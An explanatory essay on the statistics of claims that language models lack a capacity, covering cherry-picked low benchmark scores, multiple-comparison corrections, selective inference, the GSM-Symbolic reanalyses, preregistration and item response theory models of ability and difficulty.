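If a model's scores on 20 tests are drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, its lowest score will average about 51, or 1.87 standard deviations below the mean. The next two will average about 56 and 59. A critic could cite all three as evidence of a weakness even though the model has no particular weakness. The problem grows slowly with the number of tests. The expected gap between the lowest score and the mean is 1.54 standard deviations with 10 tests and 2.16 with 40.

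The same arithmetic shows when selection is a poor explanation for a low score. If the worst of the 20 scores were 30, it would be four standard deviations below the average, which should happen in fewer than one in a thousand such sets. A score that low would mean that either the test is much harder than the others or the model has a real gap.

### What should happen on a retest

A score picked for being low will tend to be higher the next time. This is regression to the mean, and it also affects claims about human limits. To show that learning can be unconscious, psychologists often select participants who score at or below chance on an awareness test and treat them as unaware. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, explains why this is an error. Luck averages out across a whole group, but not across people selected for low scores, because bad luck helped to put them there. In his simulation,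 most participants who seemed unaware actually had some awareness.

The size of the effect depends on the correlation r between the first and second measurements. If both have the same spread and the first score is z standard deviations from the mean, the second should be, on average, r × z standard deviations from it. The score of 51 in the example should rise to about 61 if r is 0.5, but only to 53 if r is 0.9.

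When the same model is run twice on a large benchmark, r can be very high. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and the standard deviation between runs was mostly between 1 and 2 points. If the spread between benchmarks is 10 points, then with noise of that size we would expect the score of 51 to rise by less than a point on a rerun. Luck is therefore a weak explanation for a very low score on a large benchmark.

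Results on single tasks are much less stable. In *WatchPoint* (2026), two runs of the same coding model gave different results on 113 of 980 tasks, even with sampling randomness turned off. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a mid-range model five times on 32 test cases. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and varied on the other 16. Someone could have cited any of 17 cases as a failure after a single run, but the model consistently failed only one of them. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on the first attempt and 52.9% within five attempts. Those figures imply that it would solve about 28% of its first-attempt failures within four more attempts.

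Four of the models used to screen questions for Humanity's Last Exam then took the finished exam, which is close to a retest. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues attribute these scores to noise in the models' answers and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. The screening rule may also explain some of the correct answers, since it could admit a multiple-choice question that one model had answered correctly.

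A low score caused by a wrong answer key or an awkward format should persist when the benchmark is rerun, because the flaw is still there. It should disappear on a new, equally hard test of the same skill. In the example, the model's expected score on such a test is 70. If it scores near 51 on several new tests, the weakness is probably real.

When a newer model does better on a test that critics had cited, two more explanations come in. The model may have improved at the skill, or its developer may have trained it for that particular test, which is tempting when a failure has become famous. Comparing the old and new models on other tests helps to tell these apart:

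| Reason for the higher score | Old model, same test again | New model, same test | New model, comparable tests nobody had cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck in the first run | Rises | Rises | No change |
| Real improvement | No change | Rises | Rises |
| Training aimed at the test | No change | Rises | Little change |

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared how models did on reported and unreported benchmarks. Models looked better on the reported ones by only 0.12 units on the study's scale, not much more than the difference between random splits of the benchmarks. This is evidence against targeted training as the main cause of rising scores in general, but an average over many benchmarks could easily hide one famous benchmark where it was the main cause.

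### What if models passed the solved tests by cheating?

Sceptics can reply that the 37 passes in the example are no evidence of the capacity, because the model may have memorised the answers or relied on shortcuts, which are rules that work on one test but fail when the conditions change. The three unsolved benchmarks would then be the only ones that still require the capacity. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) makes the general point that a system can pass a battery of tests for a capacity by using shortcuts, without having the capacity. Fodor's *Line Goes Up?* (2025) concludes that benchmark scores are not a reliable guide to general ability. Its evidence includes a test on which GPT-4's accuracy in physics fell from 65% to 26% on freshly generated questions.

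This is the best argument for relying on unsolved benchmarks. It changes one number in the calculation, the probability that a model without the capacity passes, which the example put at 0.10. If that probability is really 0.95, the same as for a capable model, the likelihood ratio for a pass is 1, and passing is no evidence that the model has the capacity.

But if shortcuts help an incapable model pass more benchmarks, each failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the capacity. Suppose an incapable model passes 90% of benchmarks through shortcuts. It then fails 10%, compared with 5% for a capable model, so a failure on a benchmark named in advance has a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.05, or 2 instead of 18. Exactly three failures in 40 would be about equally likely from an incapable model (20%) and a capable one (19%). Even if a sceptic saw the results and then chose the shortcut pass rate that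 best suited their case, 92.5%, the results would favour a lack of the capacity by only 1.26 to 1. The shortcut objection can therefore destroy the case that the model has the capacity, but showing that the capacity is missing takes more evidence.

To make a stronger case, a sceptic has to say which benchmarks a model can't pass by using shortcuts. If the sceptic had named the three benchmarks in advance and the model had then failed exactly those, the ratio of 5,832 would apply. A sceptic who calls them shortcut-proof because the model failed them is using the same results twice, first to classify the benchmarks and then as evidence.

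The sceptic therefore needs evidence that the solved tests admit shortcuts, and a reason other than the failures to think that the unsolved ones don't. A matched test can supply the evidence of shortcuts. It requires the same skill as the original but changes one feature, so a large drop in score suggests that the change caused it. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) says the underlying requirement is to distinguish the target mechanism from other ways of succeeding. It also warns that a system with a real ability and one that merely approximates it may be impossible to tell apart under the benchmark's own conditions. If so, more passes of the same kind won't show whether a system has the ability, but a sceptic who argues this should state in advance what result would.

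Fodor gives more weight to adversarial tasks, which researchers design to be hard for language models, but relying on these tasks reintroduces the problem of searching for failures. Pairs of original and altered questions provide stronger evidence, because passing the original rules out many irrelevant reasons for failing the altered version. But researchers could still try twenty alterations and publish only the one that made the model fail.

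Doubts about benchmark quality also apply to failures. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which rejects benchmark scores as evidence of general ability, cites an OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that a strong model kept failing. The auditors found material flaws in 59.4% of them. The paper uses this finding against people who are impressed by high scores, but anyone who picked one of those problems at random to show what the model could not do would probably have picked a flawed one.

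### Is one missing part enough?

A model that lacks a necessary part of a capacity lacks the capacity, no matter how many other tests it passes, just as a pilot who cannot land is not a competent pilot. This reasoning is valid if the part really is necessary and systems that have it reliably pass the test.

A system can fail a very strict test even if it has the ability being tested. *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proposes a benchmark that a system fails if it misses any one requirement. The system must also succeed on all 5,000 repetitions of every test that uses random inputs. If the repetitions are independent, a system that succeeds 99.9% of the time would pass such a test less than 1% of the time. The rule is a sensible way to keep systems from passing by luck, but a failure may show only that the system lacks near-perfect reliability.

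Adding requirements to a capacity weakens the evidence from a failure, just as searching through benchmarks does. Suppose a capacity has ten necessary parts with one test for each, and a model with all ten still fails each test 5% of the time for irrelevant reasons. That model will fail at least one test 40% of the time, so such a failure is at most 2.5 times as likely in a model that lacks the capacity. Testing the failed part again by a different method gives stronger evidence. If failing one test is 18 times as likely in a model that lacks the part, failing two independent tests of it is 324 times as likely, provided the critic did not search for the second failure too.

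Finding out which part of the task the model failed also helps. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, gives the model correct answers to the earlier steps of a task. If the score then rises sharply, the earlier steps were the main obstacle, but if it stays low, the problem is probably in the final step. On a planning puzzle that requires perfect counting over 200 moves, testers could supply the count and see whether the model finds a plan.

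If a planning puzzle also requires keeping an exact count, a critic who cites models' failures on it has to argue that keeping count is part of planning and not just part of the puzzle. An easy check is to give the same puzzle to people who plan well for a living, without supplying the count. If they fail it too, planning well doesn't require perfect counting.

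## Do corrections for multiple comparisons solve the problem?

The standard statistical corrections for searching through many results work on p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a default assumption, the null hypothesis, is true. Researchers usually reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is 0.05 or lower. Someone who tests 40 true null hypotheses this way has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent, the same odds as the critic with 40 benchmarks. A correction reduces that risk by requiring smaller p-values as the number of tests grows.

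Corrections for multiple comparisons only account for chance, so they help when a model scored badly because it happened to get unlucky questions, but do little when the evaluation harness was broken.

### Three corrections on the same results

A family is the group of tests that a correction covers. The family-wise error rate is the probability of rejecting at least one true null hypothesis in the family. The false discovery rate, a more lenient criterion, is the expected share of rejections that are mistakes. A researcher who rejects 20 null hypotheses with a false discovery rate of 5% should expect about one of those rejections to be wrong.

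Suppose a tester checks a model against a pass mark on five benchmarks. A small p-value is evidence that the model falls short. The three most common corrections compare the sorted p-values with different cut-offs (the numbers are invented):

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0100 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
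| 3 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.0250 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni divides 0.05 by the number of tests and here rejects only the first null hypothesis. Holm starts with the smallest p-value and divides 0.05 by the number of tests left, so the cut-off rises at each step. It stops at the first p-value that exceeds its cut-off, which here is the third, so it rejects two null hypotheses. Both methods keep the family-wise error rate at or below 5% regardless of how the tests are related, and Holm never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni.

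Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets each one's cut-off at 0.05/5 times its rank. It then rejects the null hypothesis for the largest p-value that meets its cut-off and for every smaller p-value. Here it rejects four null hypotheses, the same four as without correction.

Strict corrections make it harder to detect real differences. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. The Bonferroni correction raises the gap needed for significance from 1.96 standard errors to 3.23, so a benchmark needs about 2.11 times as many questions to detect the same difference, or about 1,050 instead of 500.

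### What a limit claim has to reject

The null hypothesis in a typical evaluation is that a model does no better than guessing or than its predecessor. Rejecting it shows that the model can do something, but failing to reject it shows very little, because the test may have been too small.

On a multiple-choice test with 20 questions and four options each, guessing earns 25% on average, and a model needs at least 9 correct answers to beat guessing at the 0.05 level. A model whose true accuracy is 45% will fall short of that 41% of the time. In those cases, a critic who treats "not significantly better than chance" as "cannot do it" would be wrong.

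Correcting for multiple comparisons makes this mistake more common. If the critic applies a Bonferroni correction for 40 benchmarks, the same model needs 12 correct answers and falls short 87% of the time. The correction is meant to restrain people who search for results, but here it gives the critic more failures to report.

One result in *ProactBench* (2026), a test of whether models go beyond what a user asked for, depends on the correction used. Recovery, one part of the test's score, correlated significantly with three of six existing benchmarks under Benjamini–Hochberg, but with none under Holm. The paper presents this as statistical support for the view that Recovery measures something different. But with only 16 models in the comparison, a real correlation could easily fail to reach significance under Holm.

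A claim that a model can't do something should be tested against the null hypothesis that it can, meaning that it reaches a set threshold, such as solving at least half the tasks. The critic then needs results poor enough to reject that hypothesis. A small, noisy test makes the claim harder to establish, as it should, and so does a correction for multiple comparisons. The critic also has to set the threshold before seeing the results, because otherwise they could choose one just above the model's score.

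### When a model solves nothing

Even a model that solves none of a benchmark's tasks might have solved a few on another set. If it solves each task independently with probability r, it will fail all n of them with probability (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which that probability equals 0.05:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model solves 0 of 100 problems, the 95% upper bound on its solve rate is about 3%. A Bonferroni correction for 40 benchmarks replaces 0.05 with 0.05/40, or 0.00125, which raises the bound to about 6.5%.

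| Tasks attempted, none solved | 95% upper bound | Corrected for 40 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 28.4% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 6.5% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.3% |

The usual error bars can be too narrow when a model fails every question or the test is small. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged researchers to report the uncertainty in model scores, and many now compute it with a formula based on the normal distribution. But Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that this formula gives an error bar of zero width when a model gets everything wrong, even though 100 failures don't prove that the success rate is exactly zero. The formula also gives intervals that are too narrow in ordinary cases on small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5%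 of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

For several comparisons on fewer than 100 questions, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Šidák correction. With 40 comparisons, this sets the significance threshold at 1 − 0.95^(1/40) instead of the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/40. In this example, the change only moves the bound from 6.5% to 6.4%.

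Whether the tasks are independent matters much more. If the 100 tasks are really ten near-identical versions of each of ten problems, the model has only about ten independent failures, and the uncorrected bound is closer to 26% than to 3%.

Suppose that the model could solve most of the tasks, but the harness discarded its answers, so it scored 0 out of 100. If its success rate were at least half, the probability of that score would be at most 0.5^100, or about 8 × 10^−31. Even after a Bonferroni correction, the critic would wrongly conclude that the model can't solve most of the tasks, unless the family contained more than 6 × 10^28 tests.

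The statistics are correct, because the model's success rate in that harness is below half. The mistake is in the inference from the benchmark result to the capacity, and a p-value calculated from one benchmark's questions doesn't test that inference.

To cover it, the tester has to treat whole benchmarks, not just their questions, as varying by chance. If a capable model fails 5% of benchmarks for irrelevant reasons, as in the earlier invented example, a single failed benchmark has a p-value of 0.05. Multiplying by 40 gives 2, which Bonferroni caps at 1, so a failure found by searching 40 benchmarks is no evidence against the model. This is close to the result from the likelihood ratios. But the tester needs to know how often capable models fail benchmarks for irrelevant reasons, and can't estimate that rate from scores on individual questions.

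### On how many benchmarks does the model fall short?

Readers of a claim about a model's limits often care more about how many benchmarks it failed than which ones. Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller developed partial conjunction tests for such questions, and Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) applied them to language software in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*.

A partial conjunction test checks whether at least u of N null hypotheses, one per dataset, are false. Setting u = 1 tests for an effect on at least one dataset, and setting u = N tests for an effect on all of them. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and, in the Bonferroni version, multiplies the one at rank u by N − u + 1. Starting from u = 1, the tester raises u until the result exceeds 0.05. The last u that passed is a lower bound, with 95% confidence, on the number of datasets with a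 real effect.

One of the examples compares two parsers, programs that work out the grammar of sentences. The Mate parser beat Redshift on all seven kinds of English text, with these p-values:

0.0046, 0.0376, 0.0823, 0.0912, 0.0969, 0.0979, 0.1662

Two of the p-values are below 0.05, but counting them this way doesn't protect against false positives. In the Bonferroni version, 7 × 0.0046 is 0.032, which passes, but 6 × 0.0376 is 0.23, which does not, so Mate is better on at least one dataset. A version based on Fisher's method, which combines all the p-values from rank u upwards, gives at least five datasets but doesn't identify which five. It gives a higher count because several p-values near 0.1 are unlikely to occur together by chance, even though one alone would be unremarkable.

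Fisher's method assumes that the datasets are independent. Dror and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with no real effects, two thirds of them in two groups with correlated results. Fisher's method wrongly found an effect 23.4% of the time, well above its intended limit of 5%. The Bonferroni version did so 4.6% of the time.

Correlation instead makes the Bonferroni cut-off stricter than necessary, because it lowers the effective number of tests, as it did for the geneticists. Forty identical copies of a benchmark would need no correction. Resampling methods, some of which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* compares, can adapt to the correlations. They simulate the whole set of results many times under the null hypothesis, record the most extreme of the 40 results each time, and set the cut-off so that the most extreme result exceeds it in only 5% of the simulations.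 The cut-off is therefore lower when benchmarks are strongly correlated.

The main advantage of a partial conjunction test in an argument about AI limits is that its result includes the total number of benchmarks tested. Suppose a model falls clearly short of the threshold on 3 of 40 benchmarks and clearly reaches it on the other 37. The result would be that the model falls short on at least 3 of 40, which is much more informative than citing those three benchmarks alone.

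A tester can also require more shortfalls than faulty benchmarks would explain. At the 5% fault rate used above, and with independent faults, a capable model will fail five or more of 40 benchmarks only 4.8% of the time, so five clear shortfalls would be hard to attribute to faults at that rate. But the 35 passes would still be strong evidence that the model is capable, so the better explanation could be a higher fault rate or a narrower weakness.

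### Allowing for how a result was picked

Selective inference still uses only the single cited result. It calculates how often a model of a given ability would score this low among scores low enough to be cited, whereas a standard test considers all the scores the model could have received. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (2014) develops the theory, using the example of scientists who report only the effects that look large.

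Suppose that luck gives a model's score a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points around its true average μ, and that a critic cites only scores below 50. The cited scores then follow a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with everything above 50 cut off. The probability that a cited score is y or lower is

Φ((y − μ)/5) / Φ((50 − μ)/5)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. *Location Characteristics of Conditional Selective Confidence Intervals via Polyhedral Methods* (2025) gives the mirror image of this formula, for results above a cut-off. The 95% upper bound on the model's true average is the μ that makes the probability 0.05. Leaving out the denominator gives the ordinary bound, which ignores the selection.

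| Cited score | Ordinary upper bound | Bound allowing for selection |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 38 | 38 |
| 40 | 48 | 50 |
| 45 | 53 | 61 |
| 49 | 57 | Above 100 |

A score of 30 is so far below the cut-off that the critic would have cited it on almost any run, so the selection makes no difference. A score of 49 provides no upper bound, because even a very good model that fell below 50 on an extraordinarily bad run would probably land just below it, since larger misses are rarer still. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) describes the same problem in general terms. When a result only just qualified for selection, the interval can become extremely wide.

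They also show why the Bonferroni correction is not a full substitute. In a simulation with one truly best candidate, they selected the highest-scoring candidate and gave it a Bonferroni-corrected 90% interval. The interval contained the candidate's true value 98.3% of the time overall, but only 81.1% of the time when the wrong candidate scored highest by chance. A critic who cites a model's lowest score has the same problem in reverse, because the correction is least reliable when that score is lowest by chance.

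The formula works only if someone can state the selection rule. "Below 50" is a rule, but "this one seemed telling" is not, and Neufeld and colleagues say that unrecorded exploration is unlikely to suit this method. (Shrinkage, which pulls noisy scores towards the average of comparable ones, is an alternative that doesn't need a formula for the selection.)

Sample splitting can handle informal picking. The critic uses half of the data to choose a claim and the other half to test it. Splitting the questions within a benchmark removes the effect of luck in the questions, but both halves still share the same harness and answer format. Splitting the set of benchmarks is better, because a fault in one benchmark that looks like a weakness in the model is unlikely to reappear when the critic tests the same skill on the other half. This requires both halves to include benchmarks that test that skill.

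### What survived in GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, tested whether models could solve school mathematics problems after small changes. The researchers, mostly at Apple, turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of word problems, into templates and produced 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions. In another test, called NoOp, they added a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer, and scores fell by up to 65%. Apple's summary of the paper suggests that scores fell because current LLMs "cannot perform genuine logical reasoning".

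Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, re-analysed the published scores. There were only 100 original questions, so a model that got 80 of them right had a 95% interval from about 71% to 87%. Many of the drops fell within a similar range. In separate tests, three models did significantly worse on the new versions, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. With 25 tests at the 0.05 level, we would expect about one significant result by chance.

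Ivanova and colleagues also asked whether the models as a group had declined. They could not count all 25 separately, because many were different sizes or versions of the same model. The decline was barely significant when they used the largest model from each of seven families (p = 0.047) and not significant when they used the smallest (p = 0.078).

The NoOp drops remained significant for every model. The two-sided test gave a p-value of 0.016 for both groups of seven models, the lowest it can produce with that many.

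Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the experiment in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. They tested 20 of the original open-weight models on the new names and numbers, using a statistical model that allowed some templates to be harder than others. Eight models had significant drops before correction. After Holm's correction, only phi-2 did, an early Microsoft model that fell from 60% to 39.7%. Applying Benjamini–Hochberg to the 20 published p-values also leaves only phi-2.

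The other 19 models may still have been affected. The correction shows only that there isn't enough evidence to say which models besides phi-2 had a real drop, and 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions. But all 20 took the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be slightly easier than the typical version, every model would seem to decline, so 19 out of 20 is weaker evidence of a real drop than it seems.

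The original questions were probably easier because they tended to have smaller numbers, which has little to do with reasoning. No correction for multiple comparisons would have revealed this. Długosz and colleagues found the difference in number size, and allowing for it removed the significant drop in half of the eight models. Ivanova and colleagues had noticed the same problem in the paper's sample template, which changed a child's 62 toys to between 100 and 500. They estimated that the larger numbers alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score on that question by 4.5 points, compared with its overall drop of 5.9 points, but would lower Llama-3-8B's score by less than one point.

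The NoOp drop is a harder case because it was far too large to be chance. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the NoOp questions, so the author had a model write new distracting clauses. The drop reappeared at about its original size, but many of the new clauses could reasonably have changed the answer. One, for example, said that some of a player's three-point baskets had been reclassified as two-pointers. On the 117 of 945 questions whose clauses GPT-5.5 judged irrelevant, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

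This is good evidence that ambiguous questions caused much of the drop, but the filter has its own selection problem. A language model decided which clauses were irrelevant, which favours clauses that language models recognise as irrelevant. The model rejected "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", which many people would ignore. The result is more convincing because the drop was still indistinguishable from zero when a second model kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%. Having people judge the clauses without seeing any model's answers would be a better test.

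### The family that nobody counted

Correcting for 40 tests requires knowing that 40 were run. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model scores, illustrates this with a ranking of nine models. It highlights only the eight pairs of adjacent models but corrects for all 36 possible pairs, because ignoring unreported comparisons is itself an error. Three of the eight gaps are not significant after this correction.

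When people pick benchmarks informally, there is no list of the tests to correct for. A critic may have read about 30 other tests before running one. Or a hundred people may each have tried one puzzle on a chatbot, and only those who saw it fail posted the result. Each of them could honestly report running a single test, so a correction would change nothing.

When a model solves nothing, the size of the family of benchmarks has little effect on how much of the failure luck could explain. After a score of 0 out of 100, the upper bound on the model's true success rate rises from 6.5% with 40 benchmarks to 9.4% with 1,000 and 15.5% with a million. Borderline results are more sensitive to family size. For example, a p-value of 0.001 is still significant after a Bonferroni correction in a family of 50, but not in a family of 51. Family size matters most when a faulty benchmark might have caused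 the failure, since a longer search is more likely to find one.

Before the results exist, researchers can preregister the family of comparisons by publishing a dated plan that states the benchmarks, threshold, harness and correction they will use. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, includes an item on whether the preregistered plan gave criteria for selecting or excluding tasks. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) also recommends that researchers fix the model version and exact prompts, and disclose any pilot tests. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI research venues do not require preregistration.

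Researchers can still depart from a registered plan, but registration lets readers see the changes. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether models leave out important medical information, lists its departures from the registered plan. For one hypothesis, the plan excluded empty answers, but the researchers later scored those from GPT-5.2. The list shows that under the original plan, five of six models met the criterion and GPT-5.2 did not (p = 0.08).

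Registration works best when the data do not exist yet, but anyone can run a released AI model, see which tasks it fails, and then register a plan to test it on those tasks. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose registering the experiment and running it on the first suitable model released afterwards.

They tried this on research that uses LLMs to label data, with 20 models and 11 set-ups that varied the prompts and other settings. In one task, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, although none should have been. When a set-up produced a false effect with one model, the effect disappeared with the next model in 73.9% of cases on this task and 72.7% on another. In a registered follow-up, six of seven false effects disappeared. Waiting for the next model therefore blocks most but not all results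 that come from adjusting the set-up.

The same approach suits limit claims, because anyone who says that LLMs lack a capacity is predicting that the next one will lack it too. A critic could specify the benchmarks, threshold and elicitation method now, then test the next model when it is released. But critics already know which public benchmarks current models fail, and listing only those would still be selective, so the plan must also state the pool of benchmarks and the rule for choosing from it. Even then, if a benchmark's answer key is wrong, the next model will lose marks on the same questions.

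## How do statistical models of ability tell a real gap from a hard test?

A score of 15% may mean that a model lacks a particular skill, or that the test is so hard that any equally able model would score about 15%. Exam designers have a similar problem, because pupils who sit a hard paper get lower marks than equally good pupils who sit an easy one. The designers solve it by estimating the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty together.

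### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory is the standard method for doing this. It assumes that each test-taker has a latent ability, a quantity that nobody can observe directly but that explains the pattern of right and wrong answers. Each question, or item, has a difficulty on the same scale. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is

σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

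The function σ turns any number into a probability. A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One extra unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two extra units raise it to 88%. A test-taker two units below the difficulty has a 12% chance.

Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded answers. This lets us compare models that never took the same test. Suppose models X and Y each scored 60% on different tests, and model Z scored 60% on X's test and 30% on Y's. If we treat each test as one big question, Z's scores imply that Y's test is about 1.25 units harder. Y is therefore about 1.25 units more able than X, although their scores were identical.

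*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) uses item response theory to support a claim about the limits of AI. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B short diagnostic questions in eight scientific domains, estimated each model's knowledge and reasoning ability, and used these estimates to predict success on longer research tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that their statistical model explained, and the choice of harness for 1.5%. The claim in the title rests mainly on a different analysis, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in the models' work. According to those labels, the models ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of runs. The ability estimates compare the three models with one another and do not establish a result about LLMs in general.

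### From single questions to whole benchmarks

Many developers publish only a benchmark's average score, so researchers often can't see which questions a model got right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* therefore applies a similar equation to average scores:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that controls how quickly scores rise with ability. The slope is steep when the questions are all about equally hard, because models go from failing most of them to passing most of them over a narrow range of ability, and shallow when the benchmark mixes easy and hard questions.

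The scale needs a fixed point, because adding the same number to every ability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Stretching the scale and reducing the slopes to match would also change nothing. The researchers settled both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4o has an ability of 1.77, so its predicted score on WinoGrande is

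σ(1 × (1.77 − 0)) = 1/(1 + e^−1.77) = 1/1.17 ≈ 85%

GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has an ability of 2.65, which gives 93%.

The researchers collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because those models do little to link one benchmark to another. They then used least squares to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty to discourage extreme values. The calculation took a few seconds.

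The researchers tested the model by setting aside a tenth of the scores at a time and predicting them from the rest. The predictions accounted for about 86% of the variation in the scores, with a mean squared error of 0.0098, or a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Part of that accuracy comes from capturing differences in difficulty between benchmarks. Within single benchmarks, the fitted scores accounted for an average of 71% of the variation for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40.

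A version that replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, predicted scores equally well. The curve's exact shape therefore seems to matter little for the data as a whole, though it could matter more for benchmarks where every score is low.

Epoch AI applies the same approach to newer data in its Epoch Capabilities Index, rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index includes only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) computes separate ability scores from task-level results on 30 benchmarks for AI agents, and its ranking of models is similar to Epoch's (a rank correlation of 0.84). The two collections share several benchmarks, so this is not a fully independent check.

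### A limit claim becomes a claim about a residual

A residual is a model's actual score minus its predicted score. Here are two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 2, and two invented results for GPT-5:

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Predicted score | Actual score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 3.5 | 15% | 12% | −3 |
| Fairly easy | 1.5 | 91% | 55% | −36 |

GPT-5's 55% is much better evidence of a specific gap than its 12%. Models of similar ability score around 90% on the benchmark where GPT-5 scored 55%, but they should also score about 12% on the harder one. A critic looking for something GPT-5 cannot do would probably still cite the 12%, because 55% looks respectable.

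Because the equation accounts for benchmark difficulty, it largely corrects for one kind of selection. If a critic tests a model only on very hard benchmarks, its average score will be very low, but its estimated ability need not be. The equation doesn't correct for a critic choosing the benchmarks on which a model did unusually badly for its ability.

The study found some large residuals. On SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark, the predicted scores were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on coding and Google DeepMind more on images. (Whether one number can represent a model's ability at all is a separate dispute.)

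Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. In its example, a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general index of 160, but less well on other benchmarks. A mathematics index far below the general one would suggest a weakness in mathematics, and would be harder to dismiss than one bad result because the index combines several benchmarks.

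Residuals can't reveal a gap that all LLMs share. Suppose a benchmark requires a capacity that every LLM lacks, and they all score around 3%. The statistical model then assigns the benchmark a high difficulty and predicts scores around 3%, so the residuals are close to zero. The same would happen if the LLMs had the capacity but the benchmark was very hard for other reasons, or if most of its answer key was wrong.

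So a residual can be evidence that one model lags behind others of similar ability, but not that LLMs in general lack something. To support the general claim, researchers need to compare LLM scores with scores from outside that pool, such as those of people who took the same tests. If people and models do about equally well on the other benchmarks but people do far better on the one in question, its difficulty is specific to models. A matched test, which changes one thing about the original, can also help, because the difference in difficulty between the two versions shows how much that change matters.

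### Why new benchmarks look harder than they are

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high. Few models do well on these benchmarks, so nearly all the scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve, where a large change in ability barely changes the score. The estimates are therefore least reliable for unsaturated benchmarks on which every model scores very low, which critics like to cite.

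Two very different curves can fit the same low scores. Suppose the best models have an ability of 2.5 and score 5% on a new benchmark:

| | Shallow curve (slope 1) | Steep curve (slope 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated difficulty | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Predicted score at ability 2.0 | 3% | 1% |
| Predicted score at ability 2.5 | 5% | 5% |
| Predicted score at ability 3.5 | 13% | 51% |

On a benchmark with 100 questions, the two curves differ by two correct answers for the weaker models, which could easily be luck. Yet the shallow curve puts the benchmark's difficulty almost two units higher, so if the software fits too shallow a slope, it will overestimate the difficulty. The study estimated that the best models were gaining 0.55 units a year, so they were nearly two years away from an ability of 3.5. The early scores couldn't show whether the benchmark would be half solved by then or still look like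 a serious limit.

The way a benchmark was built can also inflate its estimated difficulty. For example, Humanity's Last Exam looks harder than it is for other models when the estimate includes scores from the models used to filter its questions.

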